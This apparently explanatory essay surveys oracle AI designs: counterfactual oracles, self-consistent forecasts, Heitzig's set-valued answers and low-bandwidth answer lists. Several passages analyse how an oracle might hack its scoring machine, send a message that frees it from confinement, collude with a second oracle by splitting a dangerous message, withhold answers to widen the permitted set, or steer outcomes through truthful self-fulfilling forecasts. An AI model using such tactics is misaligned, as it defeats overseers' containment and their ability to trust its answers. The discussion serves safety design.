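An automatic system can score a forecast of a share price because the price will eventually be public. Many useful questions have no such outcome to look up. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without increasing the risk. Some of the money was for questions to low-bandwidth oracles, which must choose from a short list of answers.

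Armstrong's example was a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The funder commits in advance that if the oracle's answer is erased unread, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their work. It then asks the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. The oracle is predicting the funder's later judgement, so nobody has to define good research.

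Several entries went further by having people produce the whole answer after an erasure. In one, the oracle had to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum during some future period. If an erasure happened, a program would compare the oracle's text with the posts that readers had rated highest. In another, it had to predict the actions that a committee would recommend. In a third, the questioner promised that if no answer arrived, they would spend a week observing events and then write the most useful message they could to their past self. The oracle had to predict that message.

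These arrangements usually give people the results of work without their having to do it. Suppose a committee needs 30 days to answer a question properly and the oracle's answer is erased 1% of the time. In 99 cases out of 100, the committee immediately gets a prediction of its own conclusions. It must do the work whenever an answer is erased, because that work is what the oracle is predicting, but it averages only 0.3 days of work per question. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave Dai the main prize for counterfactual questions and explained that the best entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work.

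A perfect prediction of a committee's report would save time, but it would contain nothing the committee couldn't have produced. A forum user called evhub tried to get past this limit. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller subquestions, which would also be subject to erasure, and a program would measure the distance between the person's answer and the oracle's. Repeating this could let the oracle handle harder and harder questions. Evhub acknowledged there was no guarantee that training would produce a network with the intended goal.

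Text is also harder to score than a price. A program that judges whether two essays are similar is probably a machine-learning model, and the person who proposed predicting forum posts warned that the oracle might produce text that attacked that model. A simpler measure of similarity would be safer but cruder. Dai raises a separate concern that an oracle that can't reproduce a committee's judgement exactly may approximate it with something that reasons like a person but has different values. Armstrong also gave $150 to a contestant who noticed that oracles with overlapping forecast periods could pass back messages written by another AI.

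### The wrong world

The most basic objection is that the oracle describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the asker believes. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that people who read the answer are not in a world where they never learn it, and that they knew when they asked that they would read it. Armstrong similarly concedes in *Contest* that the answer may not mean anything real to its readers because they don't live in the world it describes.

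Specifying a world in which nobody reads the answer matters more when the answer would strongly influence events. An oracle's forecast of tomorrow's rain is the same whether or not anyone reads it. The same is true of an answer about a past event, such as the cause of an old plane crash.

Readers who understand their own influence can also correct for it. Someone who hears a forecast of 6 for company 20, and knows the 70% and 60% rule, can work out that publishing it will raise the profit to 7.8, and that a published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be right. But outside a simulation, people rarely know the rule. If they could calculate how investors will respond to any given forecast, they would already have done much of the oracle's work.

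Heitzig's objection holds when a reader wants to know what will actually happen and their reading the answer makes a large difference to it. A more capable oracle would not help, because 6 is already exactly right for the question asked. Heitzig would instead ask about the world in which people have read the answer, and let the oracle reply with a set of values.

The objection also shows that an oracle with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. The forecast of 6 raised the company's profit by 1.8 even though the oracle had no incentive to raise it. Similarly, a navigation service that tells every driver the coast road will be empty may accidentally cause a traffic jam there. Such accidents can do harm, but the training doesn't select for them.

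### Rare lessons and questions that nobody tests

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes, and each erasure leaves someone without an answer. If 1% of episodes are erased, the operators must ask about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. Raising the rate to 10% cuts that to 5,000 questions, but one in ten goes unanswered. The oracle scores zero in all the other episodes whatever it says, so in theory those zeros do no harm, but in practice they could outweigh the few informative scores. It is therefore better to leave those episodes out of training, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

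In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that a sophisticated learner could cope with the shortage of labelled cases by getting most of its knowledge from unlabelled data and using the few labelled cases to learn what people want from it. He expects it to need about as much data in total as a system with no labels at all. Developers can also train an oracle on past events before anyone consults it, then use erasures mainly to correct it as conditions change. That makes slow learning less of a problem, but an oracle may still give poor answers for a while after an abrupt change, when people are likely to want its help.

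For every question people intend to rely on, there must be some real chance that the answer will be erased before anyone reads it. If the operators exempt their most important questions from erasure and the oracle can recognise them, its reward on those questions is zero whatever it answers, so it has no incentive to be accurate.

Some questions also have no answer unless someone acts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only on the oracle's recommendation, then after an erasure nobody tries it and the automatic system has nothing to score. The solution is to commit in advance to testing the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. With a 1% chance of erasure, a hospital with 100 candidate treatments would expect to run one trial and receive 99 predictions.

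The promise has to be credible, because the oracle's best answer depends on what will really happen after an erasure. The method also works only for tests that are safe and practical to run. Nobody should build a reactor of doubtful safety to score a forecast of whether it will melt down. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues discuss the question of how to secure a healthy climate in 100 years. People could in principle follow the system's advice for a century and then score it, but this would be far too slow for training, and very harmful if the advice was bad.

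### Asking a second oracle

An operator whose oracle's answer is erased may want to put the same question to a backup oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the original oracle can anticipate it. The original oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that its own answer was erased, and in that world people will read the backup's answer.

Company 20 shows how the error builds up. Suppose the operators consult a backup oracle only when the original oracle's answer is erased, and never consult a third. If the backup's answer is erased too, nobody sees any forecast and the company earns 6, so the backup's best answer is 6. But people usually read the backup's answer, and the company then earns 7.8. The original oracle should therefore answer 7.8, ignoring the small chance of two erasures in a row. With a second backup it should answer 8.88. As the operators add more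 backups, its counterfactual forecast approaches the self-consistent one, 10.5, even though every oracle does exactly what its reward encourages.

One careful operator can follow a rule against asking again, but the rule is harder to enforce when different people own the oracles. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market, without coordinating their erasures. When one group hides its answer, traders still read the others, so each oracle trains on a market that the other oracles have influenced. The commenter feared that the oracles would eventually learn to make manipulative predictions. Dai agreed only vaguely and asked for a specific example. The chain of backups shows that the answers can at least stop describing a world in which nobody reads them, though it doesn't show that any oracle would begin to manipulate.

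To fix this, the commenter proposed that all the groups use the same random numbers in the same way, so that all their answers disappear together. Competing firms would have to agree to go without forecasts at the same time, and each would gain by secretly keeping its own. Holtman notes that his version has the same problem. If people in the planning model respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the answer is again hard to interpret.

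### Whether the oracle could manipulate its own score

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automatic scoring system can't be manipulated. In the same discussion, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, called this a large assumption. A physical machine processes the oracle's output to compute the score. If the oracle is looking for ways to get a high score, making that machine hard to hack raises the same difficulties as keeping the oracle in a box.

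Dai replied that the scoring system could be extremely simple. It could store the answer in memory with almost no processing, wait for an independently recorded result, and compute the distance between the two numbers. A program like that is much harder to attack than a human reader or a model that compares essays. Christiano added that gradient descent doesn't itself favour attacks on the scoring machine, so the risk depends on what kind of network the training produces.

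Dai then considered that a network might try to make its answer match the recorded result, or might try to make the machine report a perfect score. The two kinds of network behave identically until they have a chance to cheat, so training on erased episodes can't separate them. Even the first kind could reach its goal by changing the result instead of the answer, if it escaped its confinement. Developers would need a network that minimises its error while acting as though it couldn't influence the result, which Dai thought an unnatural kind of agent to expect from training. He later added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about his original claim that this kind of cheating "can't happen".

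An oracle that maximizes its total reward over a week could use Monday's answer, which people read and which earns no reward, to make Friday's erased question easier. The guarantee therefore needs an episodic reward and a training process that produces an oracle that maximizes reward only on the current question. Most learning algorithms in common use do optimize reward within an episode, as Christiano pointed out. Another commenter, Ofer, showed how a different procedure could fail. If developers completely scramble a network whenever it misses its goal and otherwise leave it alone, the networks that last are those that keep succeeding, including any that act to make their own later success more likely.

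Everitt and colleagues note a related limitation, which is that their diagrams apply only to agents that reason about the causal effects of their actions. A system that reasoned differently might infer a connection between its answer and its reward where the diagram has no arrow.

Dai concluded that Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to describe their designs as "both safe and useful". The criticism seems fair if "safe" means safe for any system that scores well in training. The derivation shows that an oracle gains no reward on the current question by steering its readers, provided that the scoring is secure and the reward is episodic. It doesn't show that training will give a network the goal the derivation assumes.

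### When the unread world is the one people want

People who ask for a warning usually hope that it will turn out to be wrong. Holtman makes this point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, saying that the predictions should become self-negating prophecies.

Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing this year if its owners hear nothing from the oracle. They will reinforce it if the oracle puts the risk above 10%, and reinforcement reduces the risk to 1%. No single probability can be correct after the owners have read it, because any answer above 10% leads them to reinforce the dam, and any other answer leaves the risk at 30%. A counterfactual oracle answers 30%, which is what the owners need to know because it is the risk if they don't reinforce the dam.

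In a world where nobody reads the answer, people still have every other source of information. If an engineer would have found the crack in March anyway, the 30% already allows for that discovery. The answer therefore also helps the owners judge how useful the oracle's warning is. Likewise, a health ministry can use such a forecast to learn how many people will catch influenza under its existing plans before it decides whether to change them. To compare particular changes, it would need a forecast for each.

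Warnings are also the most harmful answers to actually erase. If 1% of answers are erased, one warning in every hundred is lost, and the owners of that dam still face a 30% risk that the oracle had correctly identified. They can't look at the hidden answer "just in case", because the method only works if nobody reads erased answers, even in emergencies. Operators could train the oracle on less serious questions and exempt the dams, but its accuracy about dams would then depend on generalisation, without the guarantee that random selection provides. Holtman's version hides no warnings, but it has to estimate how people would behave without a warning, using records in which they always saw an answer.

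## Asking for an answer that stays true once it is read

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. The alternative is to ask about the world its readers are in, where they have heard the answer and are acting on it. If the oracle announces the probability p for an event, the answer should satisfy

P(event, given that the answer is p) = p.

The left-hand side is the reaction function f(p), so the answers that satisfy the condition are the self-consistent ones. For the crowdfunding campaign, where f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, the only such answer is 2/3. A reader can rely on that forecast without working out how other readers will respond. A designer who wants such answers has to know whether one exists and, if there are several, which one the oracle will give.

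### An old dispute about economic forecasts

Economists argued about whether such an answer exists long before anyone worried about oracle AI. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the argument to Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, he argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because people would respond to any forecast published with enough authority, and their response would change the outcome. He thought this set social events apart from natural ones.

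In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, replied that a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, where a forecast may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. Their proofs require the outcome to depend continuously on the prediction, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

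For a single probability, the proof can be drawn. In a square with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If f is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal along the way. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 at some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts made up of many numbers.

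### When no single answer is consistent

The proof fails if the probability of the outcome can jump as the forecast changes. Boeken and colleagues give a simple example. Policy-makers order social distancing if the forecast probability of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents the surge. A surge is therefore certain after any forecast of 1/2 or less and impossible after any higher one, so no forecast matches the probability that results from it. The dam that its owners reinforce only if they hear of a risk above 10% is another such case.

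f has a jump only if readers act at a sharp threshold that the oracle can predict exactly. If it can't, f averages over the possible thresholds and the jump becomes a slope. Suppose the policy-makers' threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range f(p) = 3 − 5p, and the self-consistent answer is 1/2. This answer is correct but hardly useful, because it makes the policy-makers as likely to order distancing as not.

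A designer also can't assume continuity just because a system looks orderly. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise and requiring accuracy only on average. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle could announce 50% half the time and 51% the other half. Its average forecast would be 50.5% and a surge would follow half the time, so the forecasts would be nearly accurate on average, although each would be badly wrong about its own case. Perdomo proves that algorithms can efficiently find such forecasts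 from observed outcomes, however the outcome depends on the forecast. The forecasts can pass many accuracy checks, including checks on particular groups of people.

Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be very poor. For example, if announcing a probability always made it the event's true probability, an announcement of 1/2 would be perfectly calibrated but have a larger expected squared error than any other. He sees this as a drawback of aiming for calibration, since a forecaster could do better by steering events towards certainty. An oracle's designer doesn't want it to reduce its error that way. But in this example every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent, so requiring self-consistency doesn't limit what the oracle may say.

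### The founder's three futures

Heitzig illustrates the problem with a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. He writes down a reaction function for her, which gives these values:

| Announced chance of success | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 0.308 |
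| 0.75 | 0.739 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 |

A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would still be accurate after it was published, but 0.8 is unstable. If someone published 0.75 and then repeatedly replaced the forecast with the chance it had produced, the forecasts would fall to 0.1. If they started at 0.85, the forecasts would rise to 0.9.

Whichever of the three answers the oracle picks, it chooses her future, and her question gives it no basis for the choice. The scoring rule doesn't either. Under the Brier rule, honest announcements of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.09, so the oracle scores no better for picking a company that will probably succeed than one that will probably fail. Something else has to determine the choice, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to pick answers that lead to outcomes it likes, without ever saying anything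 false.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how this effect could add up over many questions. A number rises or falls by one at each step. The chance that it rises equals whatever probability the system announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system that always announced 3/4 would raise the number by about 50 over 100 steps, and one that always announced 1/4 would lower it by about 50. By switching between the two, a system could hold the number near a target of its own without failing a check on its accuracy.

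Several consistent answers can exist only where forecasts have a strong effect. Suppose a change in the announcement always moves the event's probability by less than the change itself. If two different answers p and q were both self-consistent, f would leave the distance between them unchanged, which contradicts the assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a related condition for a model that developers repeatedly retrain on the results of its own predictions. If the predictions' influence is weak enough, retraining leads to a single stable model. Heitzig's statement that the self-consistency condition "usually has several solutions" is therefore too strong for forecasts that few people act on. But in the founder's case, the chance of success has to rise by 0.8 as the announcement goes from 0.1 to 0.9, so the answer she hears greatly affects her chance of success.

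Later evidence won't expose a bad choice. If the oracle announces 0.1 to a thousand such founders, about a hundred will succeed, and the records will match the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers because the data people collect after the announcement never contradict the prediction.

### Criteria written down in advance

One response is to use rules that people can inspect, instead of the predictor, to choose among self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that only answers hypothetical questions of the form "how likely is the event if the system releases the answer q?" Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor has no choice to make. Auditable code outside the predictor searches for a value of q that matches the predictor's estimate.

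If several values match, or none does, the code has to follow criteria that its developers wrote down in advance and that others can audit. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as measures of calibration on fixed data, a lower predicted probability of harm, and a smaller residual. The residual is the gap between an answer and the probability that would hold once that answer is released.

The residual can't help the founder, because it is zero for all three of her answers. It does give a verdict where no answer is consistent, but not always a sensible one. Suppose the oracle answers in whole percentages:

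| Case | Answer | Result | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 surge | 50% | 100%, with no distancing | 50 points |
| Covid-19 surge | 51% | 0%, with distancing | 51 points |
| Dam failure | 10% | 30%, with no reinforcement | 20 points |
| Dam failure | 11% | 1%, with reinforcement | 10 points |

Choosing the smallest residual protects the people below the dam but lets the epidemic spread. These outcomes differ only because of where the thresholds happen to lie. A rule that preferred less predicted harm would announce 51% and 11%. The two criteria therefore give different answers for the epidemic, and the developers must also decide which criterion takes priority.

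A rule about harm needs a definition of harm. If the founder hears 0.1, her company will almost certainly fail. If she hears 0.9, investors will put in more money and have a one in ten chance of losing it. Which of these is worse depends on what the developers count as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider this a difficult question about values and leave it to people to decide. Written criteria let outsiders see who made the choice and on what grounds, which would be hard to learn from a network's weights, but they don't make the choice neutral.

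### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule, so that the oracle itself never chooses among the answers.

He first defines what it means for a set to be self-consistent. The obvious definition is too weak. It requires that, after the oracle announces the set, the event's actual probability is one of the values in it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this definition but have no values in common, so there is no smallest set to report and the oracle would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also always meets it, but gives the founder no information.

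The second step is to allow for what readers do with a set. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.9" may decide that the truth is near the top and act on that. The oracle's answer gave her no reason not to, so it should still be right if she does. Heitzig therefore requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C is the announced set, C′ is any narrower set that a reader might adopt, and f(C′) is the probability of the event if readers act on C′. The equation has two parts. Every narrower reading must lead to a probability inside C, so no way of using the answer can falsify it. And C may contain only probabilities that some reading would bring about, which stops the oracle from padding its answer with values that could never occur.

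The narrower readings include the empty set, which stands for hearing no answer. Every self-consistent set therefore contains the no-information baseline, which is the event's probability if the oracle declines to answer. Heitzig puts the founder's baseline at 0.4, so neither the set containing only 0.1 nor the set containing only 0.9 is self-consistent.

The third step is to report the smallest set that satisfies the equation. The dam shows how to build it, if we suppose that owners who hear several values act on the highest:

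1. If the owners hear nothing, the risk of failure is 30%, so 30% belongs in the set.
2. If they hear "30%", they reinforce the dam and the risk falls to 1%, so 1% belongs in the set too.
3. If they hear "1% or 30%", they may adopt either value or both. Adopting only 1% leaves the risk at 30%, and the other two readings reduce it to 1%. No new value appears, so the set is complete.

The oracle reports 1% and 30%, although no single probability would have been correct. The answer is useful because the owners can probably guess that 1% applies if they reinforce the dam.

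Adding values to a set can add ways of reading it, and therefore probabilities that might follow, but it can't remove any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that there is a smallest set that satisfies the equation. Unlike the proofs of 1954, the theorem doesn't require the reaction to be continuous. If the forecast has no influence, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

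Heitzig wants a fixed search procedure, separate from the network, to assemble the set. The network would only estimate f for each hypothetical report. Proper scoring rules are hard to design for sets, and this arrangement also avoids that problem because the network gives ordinary probabilities that developers can score against what happens. The search could serve as one of the audited criteria in the design of Bengio and colleagues, though Heitzig notes that their code releases a single answer and his procedure produces a set.

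### From the baseline to an equilibrium

In general, the search has to consider every subset of the values found so far, and 20 values already have more than a million subsets. The smallest set can also have gaps that make it awkward to report. Heitzig therefore considers oracles that may report only an interval, and proves that under three conditions the answer takes a simple form:

- The reaction to single probabilities is continuous.
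- A higher announcement never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the span of the reactions to the individual values in that range.

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the no-information baseline, a, to the equilibrium that repeated forecasting would reach from a. The first forecast is f(a), the probability of the event if the oracle announced a. The second is the probability if it announced f(a), and so on.

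Suppose that announcing the baseline raises the probability. By the second condition, each further step raises it again or leaves it unchanged. The sequence never falls and can't exceed 1, so it converges to a limit, which is self-consistent by continuity. Any self-consistent interval must contain the baseline, and therefore the reaction to the baseline, the reaction to that, and every later step. The interval from the baseline to the limit is the smallest that contains them all.

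The crowdfunding campaign from earlier has a 50% chance of succeeding if the oracle publishes nothing. The steps climb from 0.5 towards 2/3, just as the forecasts did under repeated retraining. If readers respond to a range as they would to its midpoint, all three conditions hold, and the oracle reports "between 50% and 67%". A counterfactual oracle would report 50%, and an oracle asked for a single self-consistent number would report 67%.

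The second condition rules out most warnings, because they make the event less likely. A smallest interval still exists, but it may be of little use. For the dam it is 1% to 30%, which doesn't show that the risk will be either 1% or 30%.

The problem is harder still when the answer consists of several numbers, such as the probabilities of several outcomes. Heitzig shows that a finite family of flat-sided shapes can approximate any convex answer as closely as one likes, so the computation is sure to end. His bound on the error is 3d/k, where d is the number of quantities and k sets how many directions the sides can face. For three quantities and an error of at most 0.01, k must be 900, which gives about 5.8 billion directions. The bound may be far from tight, but the result is still well short of a practical method for detailed answers.

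### What the smallest answer leaves out

The founder's own case doesn't meet the conditions of the interval theorem. Heitzig supposes that uncertainty unsettles her, so a wide range pulls her chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. He computed the smallest self-consistent set on a fine grid. It contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered values between there and 0.40, but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline lies below the precarious answer of 0.8, so the steps that start from it lead down to 0.1 and never reach the two optimistic answers.

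He defends leaving such answers out of the interval theorem by arguing that a person who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them. That is a fair reply if people revise their forecasts step by step. But the founder might have preferred to know that success was achievable if everyone came to expect it.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. For the founder, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. It covers all her possible futures but is so wide that it is hard to act on. It is most useful to readers who need only one end of the range, such as an operator who withholds an action if the highest probability of harm exceeds a limit.

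Neither set removes the oracle's influence, and Heitzig doesn't claim otherwise. His formula for the founder's reaction shows how much the choice of variant matters. If she hears nothing, her chance of success is 40%. If she hears the smallest set and takes it as it stands, her chance falls to about 22%, and if she hears the even-handed range, it is about 41%. She and her investors could also adopt 0.9 from within that range, and it would then come true, but the choice would be theirs rather than the oracle's. Heitzig calls choosing between the two variants a real modelling decision. Designers would make it once, before anyone asks a question. That is much safer than letting a system decide case by case, but the founder's prospects still depend on it.

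They also depend on the baseline. Suppose uncertainty did not unsettle her, so the interval theorem applied. The oracle would report everything from 0.1 to 0.79 if the baseline were 0.79, but 0.81 to 0.9 if it were 0.81. The rule leaves no room for discretion, but its inputs come from the network, and near a threshold a small error in one estimate changes the whole answer. A network that did have a preference could act on it there by misstating the baseline by two percentage points.

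### Reactions that nobody has observed

Such an error would be hard to catch because building the smallest set requires estimating what would happen after many different announcements, and the oracle makes only one. If it tells the founder "0.10 to 0.90", nobody learns what would have followed "0.8". Heitzig lists this as an open question. The other ways of choosing have the same weakness, since comparing the residuals or the predicted harm of several answers also requires estimates for answers the oracle never gives.

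His work is a 2026 preprint, and it reports no experiments with trained models. The theorems take the reaction function as given and prove that a canonical answer exists for any such function. He made up the founder's reaction, and the preprint offers no evidence that a network could learn a real reaction function accurately enough.

Past forecasts can provide some of the missing information. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies several natural situations in which ordinary records are enough to learn how predictions affect outcomes, and others in which they are not. It recommends that organisations store each prediction alongside the outcome, which few public datasets do. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Both ideas work best for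 forecasts that people make many times under similar conditions, such as traffic or credit risk. A founder starts a particular company only once, and her investors hear only one answer, so the oracle would have to judge from other companies how they would respond to any other answer.

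## Limiting which answers can be given

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators have judged safe in advance. People still read the answer and react to it. Building a self-consistent answer requires estimating how readers would react to many announcements that the oracle never makes, but a low-bandwidth oracle needs far fewer of these estimates.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this list L. It leaves out e, the message that would free the oracle in their escape model, so the most the oracle can earn is the reward for a good answer.

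Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, called an oracle of this kind a "Verified Selective Agent". *Confirmed Selective Oracle* explains how one would work. People list 1,000 stocks and ask which will rise most over the coming year, and the oracle replies with one name. A year later they type in that stock's rank, and the oracle's only objective is to make this number as small as possible, so nobody has to define truth or accuracy for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the rank r(o) of the chosen answer o into a reward:

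R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of permitted answers. First place earns 1, last place earns 0, and tenth place out of 1,000 earns about 0.991.

The objective is itself unsafe because an oracle could also get a small number by manipulating the person who types it. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* therefore requires physical confinement and forbids the oracle from asking clarifying questions.

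### How to judge that an answer is safe

The design is safe only if no answer in L is dangerous in itself. If one of them would free the oracle, the oracle will pick it, even if it is a poor answer to the question.

If the list of allowed answers is short, people can review every entry, but they have to judge each one alongside the question and what they will do with the answer. For example, "yes" is a harmless answer to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but a dangerous one to "Should we connect you to the internet?" A sensible test is to imagine that an enemy will choose the answer. If a hospital would be content with any of five vetted suppliers, the most harm an oracle can do is to name the worst of them.

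Many important questions fail this test. In one entry to *Contest*, the oracle would pick a course of action from a list written by people, and judges would later score the consequences. Another participant imagined a case where one of the listed actions would stop a hostile AI that was about to emerge. The oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward. The oracle could therefore do great harm by choosing from the list, even if every action on it looked sensible.

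To allow more general answers, people can limit the length of answers instead of listing the permitted ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only shorter messages, but nobody knows how to measure K. One contest entry proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to do significant harm, but an oracle trying to escape would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the number.

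*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes drawing the permitted answers at random. Suppose a trillion designs for a machine would meet the buyer's requirements, and a thousand of them contain a hidden trap. If the operators permit each design with a probability of one in 100 million, about 10,000 acceptable designs should remain, and the chance that any trapped design remains is at most one in 100,000. The operators can do this without listing the permitted designs by choosing a hash function, a rule that turns any text into a number, and permitting only designs whose number is zero.

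The method depends on traps being much rarer than acceptable answers, and the operators have to guess how common each is. If the oracle returns nothing, they may be tempted to permit more designs and ask again. An oracle could exploit this by withholding answers until the permitted set was large enough to contain a trap.

A commenter objected that dangerous answers are often ordinary ones. A plan to cure cancer might store its results in a database with weak default security, and outsiders could copy the oracle. The post's author replied that such accidents are easier to prevent than the schemes of a superintelligence, for instance by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. That is true of this accident, but a random draw removes only rare dangers, so a flaw that most good answers share would remain.

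### Questions whose best answer survives being read

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where this makes no difference to which answer is best. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and call a reward "top answer preserving" if

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

where each side searches over all the answers o′ in L. The left side is the answer that would score best against events if the oracle had said nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it and people read it. If the two are the same, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would.

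Suppose the question is which of three crowdfunding campaigns will raise the most money, and that being named brings a campaign extra pledges:

| Campaign | Raises if not named | Raises if named, with $20,000 extra | Raises if named, with $80,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $120,000 (1st) | $180,000 (1st) |
| B | $60,000 | $80,000 (2nd) | $140,000 (1st) |
| C | $30,000 | $50,000 (3rd) | $110,000 (1st) |

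If being named brings a campaign an extra $20,000, the question meets the condition. The oracle's answer changes how much A raises, but A is still the only answer that earns the full reward. If being named brings $80,000, whichever campaign the oracle names will win, so the oracle earns the full reward for naming any of the three and can make even the weakest come first.

The operators can check the condition without knowing the whole reaction function, as long as they have some assurance that the leader is too far ahead for a recommendation to close the gap. Records of past campaigns might give them that assurance. They can also avoid publicizing the answer. In a sample entry for *Contest*, Armstrong has the programmer invest discreetly in the recommended company.

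Naming an option sometimes makes it worse. For example, buyers may rush into a recommended share and drive up its price, leaving it little room to rise further. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* accepts that an oracle may then only be able to name an option that ends up in the top ten. That is still the best answer the oracle can give, allowing for how people will react to it.

### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

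A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a five-bit answer picks out one of 32 possibilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who are sure that any five-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit answer. The operators might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest.

Suppose two oracles each supply half of a message, and people have checked the 32 possible first halves and the 32 possible second halves, but not the 1,024 messages they can form. Halves that are safe separately may be dangerous together, just as bleach and ammonia are both cleaning products but produce toxic gas when mixed. If one of the messages would lead people to release the oracles, each oracle can supply its half, and both gain more than they could by answering correctly. The oracles don't need to communicate if each can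 work out what the other will say.

Asking the oracles in sequence removes this incentive, provided that the operators can check the first half of the answer on its own. They run the first oracle, check its half, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle gains nothing from what happens later, so it does best by giving the correct half. The second could still try to complete a dangerous message that happens to begin with that half, but only 32 complete answers are possible by then, and the operators can review them all before starting the second oracle.

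Only some questions let people check the first half of an answer before asking for the second. If one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, an oracle can identify which of 32 modules contains it, and engineers can test that module before asking about its 32 parts. This doesn't work for a lock that opens only when all ten of its switches are set correctly, because nobody can tell whether the first five are correct until the other five are correct too.

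### Rewards, memory and the number of questions

A single oracle raises the same problem if its reward adds up over many questions, because 100 five-bit answers can spell out a 100-letter message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward here too.

*MONA* (2025) applies a similar rule to present-day AI agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, which can teach an agent to cheat over several steps. *MONA* counts only the current step's reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges before seeing the real outcome, because feedback from the outcome would bring the cheating back. A low-bandwidth oracle that picks stocks is rewarded for the real outcome, so it can still gain by influencing the market with its one answer. An episodic reward prevents schemes across several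 questions, but only the short list of allowed answers limits what one answer can do.

Krueger and colleagues found in simulations that rewarding an oracle only for the current episode doesn't guarantee that it will optimize only for that episode. In the *Contest* discussion, evhub warned that an oracle that optimizes for its copies' rewards could look nearly identical in training to one that optimizes only for its own.

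Operators can wipe the oracle's memory after every answer, and *Confirmed Selective Oracle* requires this reset to be perfect. But readers still remember the answers, and if the next question quotes the last answer, an oracle with no memory can still continue a message. Operators can also cap the total number of questions, which is cruder but doesn't depend on the oracle's goals or memory. Refusals have to count towards the cap, because an oracle that can choose when to refuse can use a refusal as an additional answer.

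In another contest entry, several oracles get the same question, and people see the answer only if all of them agree. A commenter asked whether dishonest oracles might agree too, since there may be one lie that would benefit them most, just as there is one true answer.

### Questions with no later fact to check

A stock's rank is public, but no public record shows which of several research projects was the best to fund. The oracle can instead be scored on the funder's later judgement, as a counterfactual oracle can. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

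This costs a second grant, which goes to a project nobody selected on merit. The judgement can also be biased. If the funder knows which project the oracle chose, that project may get more attention and a kinder assessment, in which case the oracle's choice helps it win.

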